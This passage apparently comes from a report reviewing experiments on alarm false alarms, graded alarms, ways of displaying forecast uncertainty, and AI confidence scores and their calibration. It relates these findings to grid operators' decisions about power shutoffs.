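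Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots who steered a cursor while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. The alert made as many misses as false alarms in one experiment and four false alarms for every miss in the other. The pilots steered better with the second system, as expected if fewer misses let them spend less time watching the traffic. But with a simple on-off alert, both reliance and compliance rose, although more false alarms should have lowered compliance. The pilots were also much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic with the second system, which Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain. They attribute part of the improvement to slower responses in some conditions, because a conflict becomes easier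 to judge as it develops. An operator who waits for the next model run may benefit in the same way.

About 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were still true, so it provides little evidence about systems whose alerts are mostly false. The designs also make the two effects hard to separate, because moving the threshold changes both false alarms and misses, and changing the base rate moves the two predictive values in opposite directions. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is good, but the evidence that they do not affect reliance is much weaker. A plausible reason for the overlap is that someone who sees many false alarms decides the system is bad and also stops trusting it when it gives no alert.

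### Alarms with several grades

A likelihood alarm shows how probable an abnormal condition is, for example with green for normal, yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced the idea in *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988) and tested it on people who were also doing a tracking task, keeping a moving cursor on target. According to Wickens and Colcombe, showing the likelihood made no difference to tracking, but people did better on the alarm task when the tracking was difficult.

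Grading alarms by how likely they are to be true can help people choose which ones to ignore. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared an on-off alarm that was true 43% of the time with a graded one. People responded to about 70% of the on-off alarms. With the graded system, they responded to 99% of the red alarms, which were true 88% of the time, and 31% of the yellow ones, which were true 29% of the time. They ignored more alarms overall with the graded system, but most of those were yellow.

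Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk added a fourth grade in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014). In the same simulated plant, 44 students dealt with 100 containers, 30% of them bad, and had no way to check them. Each student used one of three equally sensitive systems, which each issued 68 alarms but divided them into different numbers of colors. The names in the table count the green light as a grade.

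| System | Alarm color | Share true | Alarms issued | Average number acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grades | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three grades | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four grades | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with four grades and the most with two. They had only the color to go on, so they had to guess which alarms of each color were true. Random guessing would explain the ranking, since the counts in the table imply about 35 wrong decisions with two grades, 22 with three and 18 with four. The measured improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of bad containers that students missed did not differ significantly between the systems.

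The students with four grades acted on most amber alarms but on only one of the 34 yellow ones, so they treated yellow almost like green. They may have merged the four grades into an on-off alarm with a higher threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding an actual on-off alarm with a higher threshold. Compared with the usual low-threshold alarm, only this alarm and the four-grade one made people better at telling real faults from false alarms. Although the high-threshold alarm itself missed more faults than the others, people using it missed the fewest, presumably because they took its rarer alarms more seriously.

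Using more than four grades seems to have little benefit. In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) compared three, four and five grades with 48 participants. Participants made more correct decisions with four or five grades than with three, with no significant difference between four and five.

Merging yellow with green made sense when both kinds of mistake were equally bad, because a yellow alarm had only an 18% chance of being true. On the ridge line, 18% is above the break-even probability of 15%, so the operator should act on yellow too. The 34 yellow alarms in the experiment included about six of the 29 faults the system detected. None of these experiments shows whether people would respond to a weak alarm if the stakes justified it.

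It is also unclear whether grades free up time for other work. They did in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment but not in the comparison of two, three and four grades. In that comparison, students with the on-off alarm already ignored 44% of alarms, so there was less time to save.

Graded alarms have a poorer record when people can look at the evidence themselves. Wickens and Colcombe gave their pilots an extra "maybe" level for close cases and found no general benefit. In the first experiment, the average tracking error rose from 265 to 282 with the extra level, and when tracking was difficult the pilots also took longer to respond to conflicts. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) let people check graded alarms and found no advantage over on-off alarms when checking became more demanding. Wickens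 and Colcombe cite an exception, St. John and Manes (2002), who found that graded information improved accuracy in a visual search, though the searchers had no second task.

### Baggage screening with a graded alarm

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) varied the type of alarm and its reliability. Only 18 people took part, all graduate students. They searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items, with help from a simulated detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Six students worked at each level of reliability. Each student used an on-off alarm, a four-grade alarm and a mode that hid the images the detector classified as safe. Zhou compared performance only for the two alarms, because hiding images changes the task.

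At 90% reliability, the students did significantly worse with the graded alarm than with the on-off alarm. Their sensitivity (d′) with the graded alarm averaged 1.87. The detector alone would have scored 2.56, so the students made the result worse by overruling it. Zhou attributes this to the less certain messages, which add confusion when the detector is nearly always right.

Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems and on-off alarms or automated decisions for more reliable ones. Only the advice for more reliable systems has statistical support. At 70% and 80% reliability, the two alarms did not differ significantly. Students at 70% reliability tended to rate the graded alarm more highly, but those differences weren't significant either.

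With six people in each group, one or two unusual students could change the result. Zhou also recruited 21 students and analyzed 18, but explains excluding only one, who was less accurate than the detector. Yet the average sensitivity with the graded alarm at 90% was also below the detector's.

### False alarms in road-salting advice

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used weather forecasts, so their experiment is closer to the ridge line. On each of 60 simulated winter nights, students decided whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted brought a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. All students saw a temperature forecast, and all but a control group also got a computer's advice on whether to salt.

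*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details for 354 students. The computer advised salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of the students who got advice also saw the probability. LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost given the forecast, so that luck with the weather didn't count. The trust ratings in the table run from 1 to 6.

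| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Advice to salt that proved false | Average trust | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 2.33 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2.63 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2.74 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 2.76 | $1,042 | $997 |

The cry-wolf effect appeared when the threshold fell from 20% to 10%, which added nine false alarms. Average trust dropped by 0.3 points. LeClerc measured compliance by comparing students' decisions with those of a control group that received no advice. Students' decisions agreed with the advice 16% more often than the control group's did at the 20% threshold, but only 5% more often at the 10% threshold. LeClerc and Joslyn describe the effect as moderate, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings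 Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

Raising the threshold above 20% reduced false alarms further but didn't help much. Among students who saw only the advice, raising it to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Average trust was highest at 40%, but students followed the advice no more often than chance would predict. They were right not to follow it, because the computer no longer advised salting on many nights when it was worthwhile. Following that advice exactly would have cost $1,138 a night. Trust ratings are therefore an unreliable guide to what people will do or whether the advice is good.

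With the threshold at 20%, showing the probability saved $59 a night, compared with $16 from raising the threshold to 30%. It also increased compliance by a statistically significant amount, but the increase in trust was just short of significant.

However, salting every night would have cost $1,000. On average, students who saw only the advice did worse than that in every group, and those who also saw the probability did at most $9 better. Following the 20%-threshold advice every night would have cost $920. LeClerc excluded students who salted every night, assuming they did so to secure a cash prize.

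The share of advice to salt that was false also varied little, from 53% to 68%, so the experiment can't show what happens when 96% of alerts are false, as on the sheltered line.

### Student volunteers, frequent events and short sessions

Even the rarest events in these experiments happened more often than events usually do in a control room. Manzey and colleagues made as few as one in 20 containers bad, and students in that group still met one about every three minutes. In Zhou's experiment, 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item. If each forecast period is an hour, the sheltered line has one event in 500 hours, or about one in 60 eight-hour shifts, so an operator there could work for months without seeing a true alert.

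Learning is also much easier in the laboratory. The students in the chemical plant experiment heard a buzzer after every mistake during practice, and then the experimenters told them what share of the alarms were true. An operator has to estimate that share from a handful of events.

The sessions were short. A block of 100 containers took 13 to 20 minutes, and even the student pilots took part for only three hours over two days. No volunteer worked a quiet night shift or used the same faulty sensor for a year. Such experiments would not show alarm fatigue that builds up over weeks, so evidence for it has to come from working control rooms and hospitals.

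Students also lack an operator's knowledge of the system, and they had little to lose. In the comparison of two, three and four grades, a wrong decision cost four euro cents. Responding took one click, whereas a shutoff involves customers, crews and managers. Manzey and colleagues warn that students may have complied more readily than operators would because responding was so easy, and may have ignored more alarms because both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty. These biases work in opposite directions, and the experiments don't show which is larger.

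## Laboratory experiments on showing forecast uncertainty

In the last of those experiments, students made better road-salting decisions when they saw the probability of freezing as well as the computer's advice. Other experiments vary how the forecast is displayed and do not examine false alarms. Volunteers face the same decision with the same forecast, shown as a number, a band, a bundle of lines or a map. Most volunteers are students or people recruited online, so the results show how a display changes decisions, but not how well an operator would decide.

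### Whether a probability improves decisions

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) devised the salting game in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. They found that people made better decisions when they saw the probability of freezing or the forecast's typical error than when they saw only a temperature. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked whether uncertainty information still helps when the forecasts are poor in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*.

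In the first experiment in LeClerc's dissertation, 304 students decided on each of 120 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above about 17%. Everyone saw a temperature forecast, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". A fourth got advice from a computer that applied the 17% rule. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F for half of the nights and 6.5°F for the other half.

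The table covers the 150 students who started with the better forecasts. The costs are the expected cost per night minus the expected cost of the best possible decisions. The trust ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Shown with the temperature | Extra cost, smaller errors | Extra cost, larger errors | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
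| Frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Students who saw a probability, expressed as a percentage or a frequency, made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only the temperature. Advice alone made no significant difference to decisions or trust.

The larger errors resemble a station failure on the ridge line, because in both cases the central forecast stays the same while the spread grows. LeClerc compared students' decisions on 22 nights when salting was the right choice under either size of error. When the errors doubled, students who saw a percentage or frequency salted more often (72% of the time, up from 64%). Students who saw neither salted less often (58%, down from 63%), although the average risk of freezing had risen.

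The benefit depended on the order of the forecasts. The other 134 students saw the poor forecasts first, and for them the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust. They also gave the better forecasts a lower trust rating (2.36) than students who saw those forecasts first (2.86). Showing a probability may therefore help little once people have seen poor forecasts.

As in the false-alarm experiment, no group did as well on average as someone who salted every night, which would have cost $1,000. The best group's costs averaged about $1,013 with the better forecasts and $1,320 with the worse ones. The payment rule may be partly responsible. Students earned cash only on a final balance above the one they would have had by salting every night, so they had a reason to take risks.

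Seeing a percentage also seems to have made students less cautious just above the break-even point. On nights with a 17–23% chance of freezing, students who saw the percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. Afterwards, students who said they had used a percentage as their threshold put it at 31% on average, almost twice the correct figure. Only two of the 155 students who saw a percentage or frequency described anything like calculating the cost-loss ratio. The break-even point on the ridge line is 15%, so an operator who thinks 20% sounds low could make the same mistake.

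### Forecasts that change between issues

An alert that arrives four days before a storm will go through many updates. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) reports that forecasters sometimes hold back a change because they worry that inconsistency will reduce the public's trust. In the paper's experiment, 398 students saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday for Wednesday's snowfall, and then advised a school whether to close. Students lost 2 points for closing and 6 points for staying open in six or more inches of snow, so the break-even probability of that much snow was 33%. Each student made 130 decisions, using forecasts adapted from a real storm in 2017. Half of the students also saw the probability of six inches or more.

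Forecast errors reduced trust, but changes between Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts did not. Each inch by which Tuesday's forecast missed the actual snowfall raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 15%, while each inch of difference between the two forecasts reduced those odds by about 7%. Seeing the probability reduced the odds of a lower rating by 20%. It also improved decisions, but only by about 0.06 points per decision.

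Students gave Tuesday's forecast about ten times as much weight as Monday's in their own estimates. They also treated a change in the forecast as a sign of uncertainty. For each inch of difference between the two forecasts, the range of snowfall that wouldn't surprise them widened by 0.62 inches, and they closed schools more often. A display that overwrites the old forecast hides this change.

The small increase in trust may not carry over to other forecasts. Earlier experiments from the same laboratory, with smaller and more tightly controlled changes, found that inconsistency reduced trust, although less than inaccuracy did. In the 2023 experiment, most changes raised the forecast and the actual snowfall was usually higher still, so the changes were often in the right direction. Fewer than a third of them crossed the six-inch limit. An operator who has told a town to expect a shutoff and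 then sees the forecast drop below the limit is in a more awkward position than these students were. Still, both sets of results suggest that withholding a more accurate update is a poor way to protect trust.

### A stated probability

The simplest format gives one number for one event, such as a 20% chance of a gust above 45 mph. People often misunderstand which event the number refers to. LeClerc notes that a "30% chance of rain" could mean rain for 30% of the time, over 30% of the area or on 30% of days like tomorrow. LeClerc also cites earlier research that found people misunderstand the event much more often than the probability itself.

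On the ridge, the 20% could apply to one hour or the whole evening, and to one pole or the whole line. If it applied to each of six hours, and the hours were independent, the chance of at least one such gust that evening would be 74%. Gusts in neighboring hours are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 20%. The display therefore needs to show the limit, place and period along with the percentage.

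Replacing the number with a word is worse, because people interpret the same word differently. In research that LeClerc cites, people took "probable" to mean anything from about 50% to 95%. Frequencies are a closer substitute, but they can change how large a risk seems. In another study, clinicians thought a psychiatric patient was more likely to become violent when they read that 10 out of 100 similar patients would do so than when they read that the patient had a 10% chance. In the salting game, results did not differ significantly between percentages and frequencies.

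### Intervals and bands

An interval gives two values and the chance that the outcome will fall between them. On a chart of the coming hours, a series of intervals forms a band. People often mistake the two ends of an interval for the high and low that the quantity will reach. *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which people mistook the uncertainty range around a single temperature forecast for the day's high and low. Psychologists call this a deterministic construal error, because the reader turns a statement about uncertainty into a definite forecast. A grid operator who made this error might see a range of 900 to 1,100 megawatts for demand at 6 p.m. and prepare for demand to swing between those values during the evening.

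Readers can also mistake the edge of the band for a hard limit and assume that values outside it are impossible. Their decision then depends on which band the designer chose. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) cites mock power-shutoff experiments in which people were more cautious with a 95% band than with a 50% band.

For the ridge line, the right choice is to leave it on when every station is working and shut it off when the ridge station is lost. The table shows what an operator would do under the simple rule of shutting off the line if the band crosses the 45 mph limit.

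| Band on the display | Top of band, all stations working | Top of band, ridge station lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.7 mph: leave on | 44.0 mph: leave on |
| 70% | 44.1 mph: leave on | 46.2 mph: shut off |
| 95% | 47.8 mph: shut off | 51.8 mph: shut off |

Only the 70% band leads to the right decision in both cases. If a band contains a share *c* of outcomes and leaves equal shares above and below, the chance of exceeding its top edge is (1 − *c*)/2. Setting this equal to the cost-loss ratio gives

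c = 1 − 2C/L

which is 0.7 for a ratio of 0.15. A designer who expects operators to react to the edge can therefore put it where it will do the least harm. However, the band then suits only one decision. A warning text to customers has a lower cost-loss ratio than a shutoff, so it would need a wider band, or the display could simply state the exceedance probability.

Blurring the edge removes the sharp line, but it also changes how large a shape looks. Fygenson and colleagues found that more blur made their band appear wider, so in one experiment they kept the band sharp and put a gray haze around it.

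### Cones

The US National Hurricane Center has traditionally drawn its forecast cone, a band on a map, so that the center of the storm stays inside it about two-thirds of the time. The cone widens because the forecast becomes less certain further ahead. It does not show the size of the storm, and damaging wind can reach far beyond the cone.

Ruginski and colleagues (2016), in *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations*, asked volunteers to estimate how much damage a hurricane would do to an oil rig. Each volunteer saw one of five displays: three versions of the cone, a single track that showed no uncertainty, or an ensemble of possible tracks. The display affected the damage estimates, and people who saw a cone were more likely than those who saw the ensemble to think the storm would grow.

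The same misreading could occur with an ordinary chart of wind speed. The uncertainty band for the next five days usually widens towards the right, and an operator in a hurry could think the wind will strengthen even when the central line is flat or falling.

### Several forecast lines

Drawing individual forecasts as separate lines avoids the hard edge and shows where the forecasts cluster, but it also encourages people to treat each line as a definite prediction. *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviews hurricane studies in which people did this with ensemble tracks even after researchers had explained how to read them. If a line passes over a substation, the substation may look certain to be hit, although the line would have been somewhere else in another run of the model.

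Zou and colleagues therefore study charts in which each line really is a separate prediction from a different forecasting group. Earlier work had found that six to nine lines offered the best balance between helping people predict and keeping their trust. Such charts helped people predict outcomes better than a confidence interval did, but people trusted them less, so trust is again a poor guide to which display works better.

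When dozens of forecasts are available, someone has to choose which six to nine to show. Zou and colleagues grouped COVID-19 death forecasts into eight clusters by their final values, then picked one at random from each. They compared eight chart designs in two online experiments, with 711 and 400 people. Choosing lines this way led to the best predictions on average and left people less surprised by the actual outcome, though no design did best on every measure.

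The method draws one line per cluster, whether the cluster contains a single unusual forecast or 20 similar ones. This matters for decisions that depend on a threshold. If two of the eight lines cross the limit, the chance of crossing it is not necessarily 25% and could be much lower. NESO's proposed display, with a few scenarios for when wind power might surge, would have the same problem unless it gave a probability for each scenario.

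### Dots and icons

A quantile dotplot lets people read a probability by counting dots, each representing an equally likely outcome. With 20 dots, each one stands for a 5% chance, so four dots beyond 45 mph mean a 20% chance of exceeding that speed. Fernandes and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested the format on people deciding when to leave for a bus. With 50 dots, people's decisions earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about five percentage points more than with no uncertainty information.

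Readers could mistake the dots, which show possible outcomes, for past measurements. They may also judge the dots by eye without counting them. Matzen and colleagues saw this with icon arrays, a related format that shows a 60% risk as 60 colored icons out of 100. They asked 98 people online to imagine living in a cabin near a wildfire and to decide repeatedly whether to evacuate. People earned 5 cents for a correct decision, paid 2 cents to evacuate and lost 10 cents if they stayed and the cabin burned. With these payments, evacuating earned more on average when the risk was above 35%.

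At moderate risk levels, participants chose to evacuate more often when they saw icons than when they read the same risk as a number, such as "a 60 in 100 chance". Only four of the 98 participants were consistent across all the formats. The average decision took about two seconds, too little time to count 100 icons.

Small layout changes had large effects. The second experiment, with 48 of the 98 people, arranged the icons in rows of ten. When the risk was 38% or 39%, people evacuated 25% of the time. At 41% or 42%, where the colored icons extended into a fifth row, they evacuated 42% of the time. Scattering the icons at random raised this to 60%. Evacuating was the better choice in every case, so the scattered icons happened to improve decisions. At a risk below 35%, the same increase in evacuations would have made decisions worse.

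### Color and transparency on maps

Utilities often show risk on a map, with a color or degree of transparency for each level. *Transparent Risks* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2024) used the cabin task again to compare such maps to sentences that gave the risk to the house as a range, such as 40–50%. The 96 people in the first experiment saw four kinds of map. Two used different hues for the risk levels, one used a color gradient with contour lines, and one used a blue overlay whose transparency varied with the risk.

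This time people were more cautious with words than with pictures. One possible explanation is that a map also shows whether the house is near the safer or the more dangerous edge of its zone. That should matter less when the zones are narrow, but the difference in caution was significant with both the narrowest and the widest zones, though not with the medium ones.

The transparent map led to far fewer evacuations than the other maps. Two further experiments confirmed this. Changing the color from blue to orange did not change the pattern, and adding clear borders between the risk levels raised the evacuation rate but did not close the gap. The low rate is likely due to people finding it hard to tell which level they are in when the boundaries are faint, although the borders would then have helped more than they did.

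An earlier study by Cheong and colleagues (2016), which Matzen and colleagues used as a model, also found more evacuations with text than with maps. But it found more with transparent maps than with maps in different hues, the opposite of the 2024 result. Together, these experiments don't support a general rule that pictures make people more or less cautious. A utility needs to test the map it plans to use on the decision that map is meant to support. The same applies to charts of wind speed, since *Decisions in the Balance* reports that different charts of the same forecasts could lead to very different decisions.

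### The case against showing uncertainty

In *UncertaintyVis* (2026), people read text containing uncertain statements, with or without charts of the uncertainty. The charts didn't slow them down, which bears on the objection that operators lack time to read uncertainty when they most need help. 75% of participants gave the charts one of the top two ratings on a seven-point preference scale. Accuracy was about the same either way, so the study is better evidence that such charts are harmless than that they are useful.

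Reading a forecast without a deadline is also easier than reading one in a control room during a storm. Cheong and colleagues imposed time pressure on the wildfire task. According to Matzen and colleagues, people with enough time made the correct decision more often with numbers than with maps, but under time pressure they did significantly worse with numbers. The best display for planning a shutoff two days ahead may therefore be the wrong one for deciding in the last ten minutes.

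Showing uncertainty can also make people less confident. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a hospital study with a specialized group of users, participants were significantly less confident in their decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty. Confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task, so the drop may not have been harmful. A manager could still reasonably worry that a less confident operator will hesitate, and the study doesn't settle whether that happens.

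The misreadings described above are a stronger objection. But Fygenson and colleagues point out that when a display leaves out uncertainty, people supply their own estimates, which vary widely and may not fit the evidence. In the salting game, for example, the most common threshold among students who said they had used a temperature threshold was 34°F, two degrees above freezing, so they had added their own safety margin. When the forecast errors doubled, students who weren't given a probability could find out only by comparing the forecasts with the actual temperatures, which they saw after each decision.

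The last objection is that a probability leaves the hard part of the decision to the reader. LeClerc quotes an Army Corps of Engineers general who told meteorologists in 2013, "We need less data and more decision-level information." The salting experiments offer some support for this view, since hardly any students worked out the threshold themselves. But giving students the answer was not enough. In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc explained either the mathematics behind the computer's advice or why following it would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved trust or the expected cost of decisions.

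A third experiment, with 178 students, combined the advice with a probability. Decisions cost an average of $1,034 a night with advice and a percentage, $1,054 with advice and a frequency, and $1,121 with only a temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best. The design is sensible because the advice supplies the threshold and the probability shows how close the forecast is to it. But no group saw a probability without advice, so the experiment can't show how much the advice added.

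Combining advice with a percentage also failed to reduce mistakes when the chance of freezing was just above the 17% break-even point. Students who saw both left the roads unsalted on 60% of those nights, compared with 55% for students who saw only the temperature, and the difference was not significant. Advice without a probability reduced these mistakes from 52% to 43% in the second experiment but made no difference in the first. None of the displays reliably got students to take the precaution in these cases, which are the decisions that matter most for an operator facing a 20% chance of a disastrous fire.

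## Experiments on showing an AI model's confidence

Students in the salting game could see the chance of freezing, but not whether that night's forecast was less reliable than usual. A confidence score is meant to show this. Most experiments on such scores use tasks unlike control-room work, such as identifying cities from photographs, and most of the participants are members of the public.

### Where a confidence score comes from

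Many confidence scores come from a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories and gives each category a number between 0 and 1. The numbers add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, but they still need calibration. Li and Steyvers note in *Learning to Trust* (2026) that neural networks are particularly prone to overconfidence. Developers can correct this by comparing old scores with outcomes and rescaling the scores, but the correction holds only while new cases resemble the old ones.

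Another source is disagreement within an ensemble, here several copies of a model trained from different random starting points. Wide disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* defines as uncertainty from limits in the model's knowledge, such as too little training data. The rest, aleatoric uncertainty, is variability that more data can't remove. However, copies that share data and inputs can all be wrong together. If every copy relies on the frozen wind gauge, they may all wrongly forecast a calm evening.

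*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) lists three kinds of confidence score for language models: the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced, a score the model states when asked, and the consistency of its answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Stated scores can be badly wrong. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to give a number.

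### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction, the method that sets the width of an interval from past errors, can also produce a list of possible answers. Suppose a model diagnoses a pump as healthy or as having one of three faults. The developers take 99 past cases that the model did not train on. For each one, they calculate

s = 1 − (the model's probability for the diagnosis that proved correct)

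They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, which is 0.85 in this example. For a new case, the display lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives bearing wear 0.55, misalignment 0.30, healthy 0.10 and a seal leak 0.05, the display lists bearing wear and misalignment.

In general, with n past cases and an accepted error rate α, the cutoff is the result ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

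P(the correct answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

It assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's value of s is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces longer lists.

The guarantee holds on average across cases, so it does not give this particular list a 90% chance of containing the answer. The guarantee can also fail when an input is missing. Suppose the pump's vibration sensor fails and the software substitutes its last normal reading. The model gives "healthy" a probability of 0.92, and the list shrinks to that one diagnosis. All 99 past cases had a working sensor, so the guarantee does not cover this one, but the operator sees a single diagnosis, as they would when the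 diagnosis is clear. One fix is to recalculate the cutoff from past cases with that sensor's readings hidden, as Zaffran and colleagues did for prediction intervals.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three choices for each. They answered, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence differed between groups.

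| AI's average score | Advice adopted | Average gain in accuracy | People who noticed the score was too low or too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

When the AI's confidence scores were ten points too high or too low, people lost roughly 40% of the benefit of its help. They followed more wrong advice when the scores were too high and rejected more correct advice when the scores were too low. Most people did not notice that the scores were off. In this experiment, calibration meant only that the AI's average confidence matched its overall accuracy, so even the calibrated AI may not have been right on 90% of the answers it scored at 90%.

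In a second experiment, another 126 people learned during practice whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and got feedback on each answer. About three-quarters now recognized a miscalibrated score. Participants followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected its correct advice more often. Their final accuracy did not significantly improve, so warning people that a score is too high is a poor substitute for correcting it.

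Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to correct for biased confidence scores when the conditions are easy. They had 200 people watch moving dots for one second, see an AI's answer about which color had more dots, and use its confidence score to judge whether the answer was right. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so only the score was useful. The AI was right half the time, and people got feedback after each of 50 trials. People shown scores that were too high judged 55% of answers correctly in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten, while the share of wrong AI answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. People shown unbiased scores, or scores that were too low, finished with about the same accuracy.

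The scores made this task unusually easy. Under the experiment's parameters, even in the unbiased group, an answer scored at 60% was right about 96% of the time, so people only had to find the score that separated mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones. Unlike the people judging photographs, they also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. Control room operators would find it hard to get 50 rounds of feedback, because real events are rare.

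A fourth group saw reversed scores, with high confidence on the wrong answers. Their accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of them never learned the pattern. The frozen gauge has an effect similar to reversed scores, and an operator who has spent months learning to trust high scores will be badly prepared for it.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the confidence the AI showed. Suppose an operator is right 60% of the time but feels 70% sure. If the model shows 90% confidence and the operator's own confidence rises to 80%, the gap between the operator's confidence and accuracy doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. When the AI acted as a peer in the experiment, larger gaps were associated with less accurate joint decisions.

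Showing a low confidence score can also harm performance. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of software for breast-cancer diagnosis, low scores made participants trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer to reach a diagnosis. Their performance fell slightly but significantly. The paper attributes the fall to overreliance on the AI, but participants who trusted the AI less may instead have rejected correct advice.

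### Words, numbers and the meaning of "confidence"

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a label of high or low confidence, some with a percentage (85% or 30%), some with sources, and some with nothing added. The experimenters gave both high and low scores to right and wrong answers, so the scores did not indicate whether an answer was right.

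People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a small difference given how far apart the confidence scores were. They trusted answers with a word label slightly more than answers with a percentage, but this difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Average trust also fell at that point, by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high score and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low one. These are all ratings of a single screenshot, so they don't show whether words or numbers lead to better decisions.

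Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but an operator who thought the system had already checked an alert would see no reason to phone a crew. A display could avoid some of this confusion by replacing "85% confidence" with "right in 85 of the last 100 similar cases", if the record supports it.

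According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people interpret "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" consistently enough for standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. But it also cites a review of 20 studies in which groups broadly agreed on what the terms mean, with the notable exception of "possible", so the middle of the scale is its weakest part.

Another option is to show the model's track record. In the nurse-scheduling study, 16 hospital staff looked for the days with the most uncertain forecasts of staff absence, using bands the researchers had drawn by hand. They found an average of 44% of those days with the bands alone, and 75% when they could also open a chart of last month's forecasts and outcomes. On a similar question about care demand, the share fell from 41% to 28%, though not significantly. The staff always used the version with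 the track record last, so practice may explain the improvement.

### One score or several

A single confidence score can hide the weak part of an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed scores on 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model. The model was right on four of the questions. One group saw no score, and the others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading that marked uncertain words. The researchers did not choose questions based on how good the scores were, because they wanted to reflect current methods, which are often overconfident.

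None of the scores improved accuracy, which was 66% without a score, 65% with scores for words or steps, and 62% with a single score. The differences were not significant. People with word-level shading agreed with the model more often, on 73% of questions compared with 67% for people without scores, and there was no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. People who saw a score for each step checked less, clicking a source link on 32% of questions compared with 56% for people without scores, and they ran fewer web searches.

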